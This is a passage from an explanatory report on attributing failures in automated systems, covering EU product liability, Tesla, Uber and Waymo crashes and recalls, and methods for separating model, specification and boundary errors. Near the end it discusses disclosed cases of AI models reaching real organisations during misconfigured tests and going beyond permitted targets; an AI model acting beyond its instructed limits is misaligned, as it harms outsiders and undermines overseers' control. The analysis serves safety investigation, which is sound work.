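The AI Act mostly sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation afterwards. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions and the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

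The European Commission's original proposal referred to foreseeable "use and misuse" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, 2022). The final article, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), mentions only use. But the directive also has recitals, introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law. Under one of these, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Under the same recital, warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe.

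A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by declaring a narrow domain, but it can still argue that a particular misuse was unreasonable. A later recital describes foreseeable use as including the results of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which lends some support to that argument when the user has broken the law. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this wording with the example of lost concentration, since a driver's distraction may be both predictable and a breach of traffic law.

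Component suppliers get more protection. A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The maker of the take-off component could use this defence if the aircraft manufacturer had ignored the component's Mach 0.4 limit. The aircraft manufacturer would have no such defence against an injured passenger, so a declared domain can protect a supplier without leaving the victim uncompensated.

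The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date given in a correction published in May 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. The previous directive still covers older products, so it applies to a car sold in 2025 even if the car crashes in 2027.

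### The Delray Beach crash

Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a manufacturer states a boundary in the manual but does not enforce it. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 with Autopilot switched on hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, and the car's driver died.

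The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, lists the conditions for using Autopilot given in the owner's manual. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings. The five miles of highway around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways, and the investigators concluded that the road was "clearly outside" Autopilot's operational design domain.

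During the investigation of another fatal crash, Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This is partly right, since J3016 lets the driver decide whether to switch on a Level 2 feature. But the driver's freedom to choose a road doesn't change which roads the engineers designed the feature for. The NTSB also pointed out that existing Level 2 systems could identify the type of road and determine whether it was suitable.

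Autopilot's check on the driver was also too slow to help. It measured whether he was applying force to the steering wheel, and it detected none in the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 miles per hour, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, or about 770 metres. The driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, about 300 metres from the lorry, so no warning was due and the check worked as designed.

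The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. An attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to react. The NTSB listed Tesla's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage and Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits after a similar fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and Tesla had not officially responded.

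They also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas NHTSA can pursue recalls. After Williston, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a safety defect.

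NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways. It did not block the feature on all roads outside those highways, so it fell short of what the NTSB had recommended. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It then opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked.

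### The Florida verdict

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. As in Delray Beach, the road had cross traffic, which put it outside the ODD under the conditions in the manual that the NTSB had examined.

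McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, and their case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

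Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Tesla argued that the verdict contradicted Florida law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. A judge deciding such a request considers whether the jury could reasonably have reached its conclusion and does not retry the case.

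Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the briefs there repeat much of the argument about foreseeable use. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warn that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

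Both effects are possible, and one verdict can't show which is larger. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) summarises the victims' case as a claim that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. That is narrower than claiming that carmakers must prevent all recklessness. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

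The new EU directive would treat shared fault differently. Under it, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. McGee was a third party in relation to the two people he hit, so they could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, which could then have recovered a share from him if national law allowed. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, a court could have reduced his compensation because of his own carelessness.

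### Why a verdict on the company is not a verdict on the model

The Florida jury, NHTSA and the NTSB each addressed a different question, and none had to decide whether a learned model inside the car had given an output that it was required not to give. The jury decided that Tesla was partly responsible for the harm to two people. NHTSA's investigation led to a recall over the way Autopilot kept drivers engaged. The NTSB looked for causes to prevent more crashes. It states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

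After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told investigators that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the lorry. Tesla also said it had not designed the automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic, and braking required the camera and radar to agree, which they never did. Whether the vision model failed depends on its specification, which the NTSB's report does not include. If the specification covered any large vehicle in view, the model failed. If it covered only vehicles travelling ahead in the same direction, the model may have met it even though the car hit the lorry.

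Legal responsibility could also have been the same with a perfect vision model. If the model had identified the lorry in every frame but the braking software had ignored crossing vehicles, as it was designed to, the driver would still have died, and the complaint that Tesla let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads would be just as strong. In the Key Largo case, Tesla argued that McGee was overriding Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. If so, the car might not have stopped even if the model had recognised everything in front of it. The jury could still hold Tesla partly responsible for how it designed and presented the system.

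Conversely, a model may misread a stop sign on an empty road, well inside its domain, and nobody will sue because nobody was hurt.

Courts can also reach a decision without knowing whether an error came from the model, its training labels or the software around it. Under the new EU directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. If the manufacturer can't rebut the presumption, the victim receives compensation.

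## Assigning an error to the model, the specification or the boundary

A court can compensate a victim without establishing which part of a system went wrong, but engineers need to know this before they can repair it. If a detector missed a pedestrian because it had learned from too few examples, more training data may help. If the labelling guide didn't cover that kind of pedestrian, more data labelled under the same guide will have the same problem. Neither more data nor a clearer guide helps if the vehicle should not have been driving in those conditions.

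### Five questions to ask in order

Engineers can work through five questions about an unwelcome output. The table shows where they should look first when the answer is no.

| Question | Where to look first if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Was the input valid? | The sensor or software that supplied it, or a specification that gave the model no way to refuse |
| Was it inside the declared domain? | Whatever should have kept it out, or the position of the boundary |
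| Would qualified people agree on the answer? | The specification, which has to cover inputs on which they disagree |
| Did the specification state that answer? | The specification |
| Could another model have given that answer? | The specification, for demanding more than the input allows |

If every answer is yes, the error belongs to the model. Asking the questions in this order saves work, since nobody needs to ask doctors for a diagnosis when the image is not a scan. If an answer is no but the input is valid, engineers should still ask the remaining questions, because an input can be both outside the domain and badly labelled.

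To judge whether an input was valid, engineers need the exact input the model received. Pai explains that once a model has stopped learning, it always gives the same output for an identical input, so engineers can replay the saved input and see whether the error returns. If it doesn't, the saved data may be incomplete or the fault may be in other software. Engineers can still mistake a faulty input for a valid one if it looks normal, as when a scaling error turned an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000.

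Deciding whether an input was inside the model's declared domain requires the declaration in force at the time and measurements of the conditions it names. The main danger is that developers will claim after an accident that the declaration always implied an exclusion it never mentioned.

Several qualified reviewers should label the input to test whether people agree on it. They should label it blind, as in the audits described earlier, and with the same information as the model. They also should not know what happened next, because a reviewer who knows that someone died may find a figure in a dark image that she would otherwise have missed.

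Engineers can check the specification by reading the labelling guide and a sample of the training labels, since annotators may not have followed the guide. If people pushing bicycles are pedestrians under the guide but annotators labelled a third of them as cyclists, the model learned from contradictory labels. Pai includes errors in requirements among the causes of failures, so an investigation is not complete just because it finds that the model did what its specification required.

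Answering the last question requires giving other models the same input. If one gives the right answer, the input contained enough information. If they all fail, it may be because they learned from similar data, and a person's success on the same input would still show that the task was possible. A newer model's success can mislead if its developers trained it on the incident. Even without such training, another model's success does not show whether the original model failed because of too little data or a poor training procedure. Hodge and colleagues distinguish these causes because they need different repairs.

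### A log of 200 missed pedestrians

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle's detector encounters 10,000 pedestrians and fails to report 200 of them as pedestrians. A second sensor or a later image confirms each time that a person was there.

In 90 cases, the person was clearly visible and the conditions were inside the declared domain. Reviewers agreed on the answer, and the labelling guide states it. If a second model detects 70 of these people, that is good evidence that the first model was at fault in those 70 cases. The second model's failure to detect the other 20 does not excuse the first model, because reviewers could see the person in the same images.

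In another 40 cases, annotators split over whether the image showed a person or something else, such as a post. The later evidence establishes what was there, but not whether the detector could have identified it from the image. Many of these misses are failures if the specification required the detector to report any shape that at least a fifth of annotators took for a person. If only the majority label was required, the detector may have met the specification in some of these cases.

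Thirty people were pushing bicycles, and the labelling guide does not specify whether they are pedestrians or cyclists. The detector is therefore not at fault for labelling them cyclists, but it is at fault if it reported nothing, because that is wrong under either reading of the guide. If it reported nothing in eight of the 30 cases, those eight should be counted with the 90.

In 25 cases, snowfall exceeded the declared limit. The detector was not required to find these people, but the vehicle was still driving. Either something failed to stop the vehicle at the boundary, or the designers excluded weather that it was certain to encounter.

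The last 15 people were in glare from a low sun, which the declaration does not mention. Every declared condition was satisfied, so these cases are formally inside the domain. The designers may reply that they would have excluded glare if they had thought of it, which would make these inputs novelties in Kaakai and colleagues' sense, but this reply is weak because Kaakai and colleagues list brightness and contrast among the parameters for optical sensors. A sensible default is to count an unlisted condition as inside the domain until someone changes the declaration, and to apply the change only to later cases, so that designers do not benefit from leaving a condition out.

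The detector's failure rate depends on which groups count. Each row in the table adds one group to the row above.

| Misses counted as failures of the detector | Number | Share of 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases inside the domain | 90 | 0.90% |
| Unlisted glare as well | 105 | 1.05% |
| People pushing bicycles as well | 135 | 1.35% |
| Images that divided annotators as well | 175 | 1.75% |
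| Snow beyond the limit as well | 200 | 2.00% |

The lowest figure slightly understates the failure rate, because it leaves 110 misses out of the failure count but keeps every encounter in the total. If 9,000 of the encounters were clear and inside the domain, the failure rate on those was 1.0%.

The detector missed the same 200 people under every rule. If one miss in 50 leaves the vehicle too little time to brake, four people are in danger whether the developer reports an error rate of 0.9% or 2.0%. A safety engineer therefore needs the total number of misses, while the engineer improving the detector needs the breakdown by cause.

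### The matching entries in a failure analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) records what a part did wrong separately from why it did so. Lists of machine learning failures often mix the two. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) questioned a published taxonomy for doing this. Many of the taxonomy's entries were failures of learned components, but others were development problems that would cause those failures.

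The entries for the 200 misses could look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | How engineers could notice it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses a clearly visible pedestrian | Gaps in the training data or in learning | Compare outputs with reviewed recordings | Add examples or change the model |
| Detector | Gives no warning of a possible pedestrian | No rule for uncertain images, or too little detail in the image | Collect several labels for each image | Require a probability and slow down above a set value, or improve the sensor |
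| Detector | Labels a person pushing a bicycle inconsistently | Gap in the labelling guide | Look for contradictory training labels | Define the label, correct the data and retrain |
| Domain monitor | Lets the vehicle continue in excessive snow | Nobody measures snowfall or enforces the limit | Compare trips with weather records | Stop the vehicle, or widen the domain and retrain |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian in glare | Designers overlooked glare | Look for clusters of misses when the sun is low | Require detection in glare, or declare a limit and enforce it |

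The worst effect is the same in every row. The driving software has no record of a person in the road, the vehicle fails to slow down and the person may die. That effect is Category I on the US military scale described earlier, so the engineers cannot give the snow entry a lower severity just because the detector was outside its domain.

The snow entry lists a different part because the detector had no requirement to violate. An analyst who examined only the detector might leave out those 25 misses, although they are as dangerous as the rest. The analyst therefore has to decide what was required before writing the entry.

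### Recording the danger before assigning the error

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) offers a way to record dangerous outputs without having to decide whether they were failures. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to harm, and a hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component's output can help cause one. The paper proposes using these modes alongside FMEA, because some failures are harmless and some dangerous outputs are not failures.

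They compare an output's error with three limits. The first is how far an output can be from the reference value and still count as accurate, the second is the error the requirement allows, and the third is the error at which the output becomes unsafe. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the edge of a lane. An estimate is accurate if it is within 10 centimetres of the true distance and meets the requirement if it is within 30. An estimate that is 40 centimetres off fails the requirement, but it may be safe in a wide lane where the vehicle has 50 centimetres to spare. In a narrow lane with 20 centimetres to spare, an estimate that is 25 centimetres off meets the requirement but is unsafe. Beside a barrier with only 5 centimetres to spare, even an accurate estimate that is 8 centimetres off could cause a crash.

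Smith and colleagues also separate expected performance, which developers required and anticipated, from unexpected performance, which they neither anticipated nor saw in validation. This gives four modes.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A model correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply because of roadworks, and the car drifts into the next lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
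| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left, as its training rewarded, while an oncoming aircraft follows the rules and banks right |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

Developers can prevent many expected problems by including known dangers in the training data and tests. Smith and colleagues think that unexpected problems are more likely to need protection during use, such as monitors or a backup system built differently.

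The four labels still involve disputed judgements. "Accurate" needs a reference value, and for the unmanned aircraft that value comes from the training reward. Someone using the five questions would say the reward specified the wrong manoeuvre. "Expected" depends on how hard the developers looked, so a careless team will find more of its hazards unexpected. But engineers can record that an output crossed the safety limit without settling either question. They need to work out the component's limit from what is safe for the whole system, and Smith and colleagues leave the method to others.

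In the invented log, engineers could mark all 200 misses as potential hazards on the day they find them and add the causes later. The approach also reveals a danger that would not appear in a count of wrong labels. Suppose the labelling guide says that people pushing bicycles are cyclists. The answer "cyclist" is then accurate, but dangerous if the driving software assumes that cyclists ride along the lane and never walk across it.

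### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the driving system classified her.

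| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
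| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It therefore never recognized that the pedestrian was walking across the road, although its sensors tracked her for more than five seconds.

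With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was likely. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Even if it had braked immediately at the maximum Uber allowed, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. It sounded a warning and began to slow gradually, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

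The input was valid, since the system reported no sensor failures. The vehicle was also inside its declared domain. Uber allowed testing on mapped city routes at up to 45 miles per hour, excluded heavy rain and snow, and set no limit for darkness. The road was dry, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, but the limits did not exclude them. Operators said they met such pedestrians routinely, and Uber trained its operators for these encounters, so this was a known condition.

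Whether qualified people would agree on the answer depends on the input they see. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before the impact, so a reviewer with only those recordings might not have spotted her earlier. But the radar detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, and the investigators found that visibility for people at the site was much better than it appeared in the video. In a later test, a police officer driving at 5 miles per hour saw a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

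The specification is the weakest point. "Bicycle" might have been an acceptable label for someone pushing one, depending on Uber's instructions to its annotators. But Uber's software had no assumption that would lead it to predict that someone labelled "bicycle" would walk across the road. Even with a correctly labelled pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the software could use only her movement to predict that she would cross, and only if her label stayed the same.

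In a simulation by Uber, another version of the software, from September 2018, identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information. However, Uber had also changed how the system predicted paths and braked, so the result does not show what better classification alone would have achieved.

The unstable classifications may therefore be a model error. Discarding the earlier positions and making no provision for people crossing elsewhere were errors in the design and specification. Uber arguably also made a boundary error by allowing the system on streets where it was certain to meet people whose movements it could not reliably predict. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this anticipated risk.

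The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, rather than any of these. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. This is consistent with the technical attribution, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death however the system classified the pedestrian, but her attention would not have corrected the classifications.

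### A flooded road in 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the robotaxi company Waymo submitted on 6 May, describes an empty Waymo vehicle that on 20 April reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they might also slow down without stopping on faster roads.

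The detection was correct, so the error lay in the response. If Waymo's specification required the vehicle to stop for water that might be impassable, the software did not follow it. If the specification required the vehicle only to slow down, the software followed it and the specification was wrong. The recall report leaves the cause field blank, so it does not show which happened.

Waymo's first remedy changed the boundary. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-based restrictions and map changes to limit where and when its vehicles drove, so that they were less likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

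Keeping vehicles away from floods was sensible because it reduced the danger at once, but it does not show that the error was in the boundary. It would have worked equally well if the fault were in a model, a rule or a map. The new boundary also does not excuse the earlier event, because the vehicle was driving under the old limits.

### When one error has several causes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo vehicles that drove into freeway roadworks. It attributes this to the vehicles giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks. In six events in Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognised. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes.

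A failure to recognise roadworks may be an error in a perception model. The wrong priority could come from a rule someone wrote or from behaviour the system learned. Some of the roadworks were planned, so better operating information might have kept vehicles away. Waymo's remedy addressed all three possibilities by improving recognition, changing the priorities and adding better ways to identify planned roadworks. Making all three changes is the right way to protect people quickly, but a later fall in incidents will not show which one was responsible.

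Engineers can learn more by replaying each event with one change at a time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they replay the 13 events with these results:

| What prevents the event | Events |
|---|---|
| Only better recognition | 4 |
| Only better priorities | 5 |
| Either change on its own | 3 |
| Only both changes together | 1 |

Better recognition alone would prevent seven of the 13 events, and better priorities alone would prevent eight. These add up to 15 because three events are counted twice, since either change would prevent them, and one is not counted, since neither change alone would prevent it. There is no uniquely correct way to turn such results into percentages of blame. Engineers learn more from a report that lists the combinations than from one that assigns 47% to recognition and 53% to priorities.

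The same is true of Tempe, where several changes might each have saved the pedestrian. Each one matters even if another would have been enough. Safety engineers build in several protections because any one of them can fail. Uber removed one that might have worked by switching off the car's original automatic braking while its own system was driving.

### Does a faulty test boundary clear the model?

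Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. The companies had meant to confine the models to the tests, so the boundary was at fault. Whether the models were also at fault depends on what their instructions allowed and what information was available to them.

A test has a technical boundary, which limits what a model can reach, and an instructed boundary, which limits what it may act on. If the developers told a model that everything within reach was part of the exercise, and nothing suggested otherwise, the model followed its specification by acting on what it could reach. The harm would then come from the specification and the technical boundary. But if the instructions named the permitted targets and the model went beyond them, the model made an error, even though the technical boundary also failed.

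The hardest case is a model that had ambiguous instructions and some evidence that the organisation was real. Investigators could give the same instructions and evidence to several experienced testers, without telling them the outcome, and ask whether they would stop. If nearly all would, the model should at least have paused to ask. If they disagree, the specification needed a rule for doubtful targets. Running other models on a safe copy of the test would also help, because if one stopped, that would show the available evidence was enough.

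The misconfiguration explains how the model's actions could affect outsiders, but not why the model chose them. In a properly sealed test, the same actions would have harmed nobody, and the developers might have recorded a success. They would still need to know whether the model had ignored evidence that it should stop, because repairing the barrier would not change that behaviour. If the developers also set up the test, they could still be at fault even if the model was not.

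### Who carries out the attribution

Companies usually hold the records needed to answer these questions, and they often have the most to lose from the answers. When a manufacturer writes the specification for a supplier's component, each may prefer to blame the other's work. A developer may even be willing to blame its own model if a software update sounds cheaper than restricting where the product can operate. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers whose model fails verification can gather more data or redefine the component's requirements. Both can be legitimate, but new requirements can turn a failure into a pass without changing the model.

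A dispute over school buses shows why a company's account needs checking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo vehicles that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing red lights or retracted its stop arm. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped, so the required behaviour was clear. A letter to the Austin school district said that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. A reply, apparently from the district and quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, said that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and described a vehicle passing a stopped bus while a student was still in the road.

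The district had its own interest in the dispute, but it also had recordings that Waymo did not control. The recordings could at least show that violations had continued, while reassurances from the company and complaints from the district could not settle whether the updates worked. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025, before the recall, and the NTSB also investigated.

Outside investigators often depend on the company too. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the detailed record of what its system had detected. The NTSB compared the vehicle's recorded movements with data from Volvo's separate modules and found them consistent. That supports the record of speed and braking, but it cannot confirm how the system classified what it detected, because only Uber's system recorded that. The operator told investigators she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's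 data showed no interaction, and a video service's records showed her account was streaming a programme.

Volvo's simulations also call for caution because the company had a reason to defend its product and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In these simulations, the original braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a separate organisation, supported this result by recreating the crash with a dummy on a test track. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

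Independent reviewers are most useful for the questions about the domain, the reference answer and the specification, because the answers depend on judgement and are the easiest to distort after an accident. The company can limit its discretion by preserving every version of the declaration and the labelling guide. As with the "undetermined" verdict, it should also fix the counting rules in advance and let outsiders apply different ones. In the invented log, outsiders who saw all five groups could reject the developer's argument about glare and recalculate the rate themselves. If the developer published only the 0.9% figure, they would have to take every exclusion behind it on trust.
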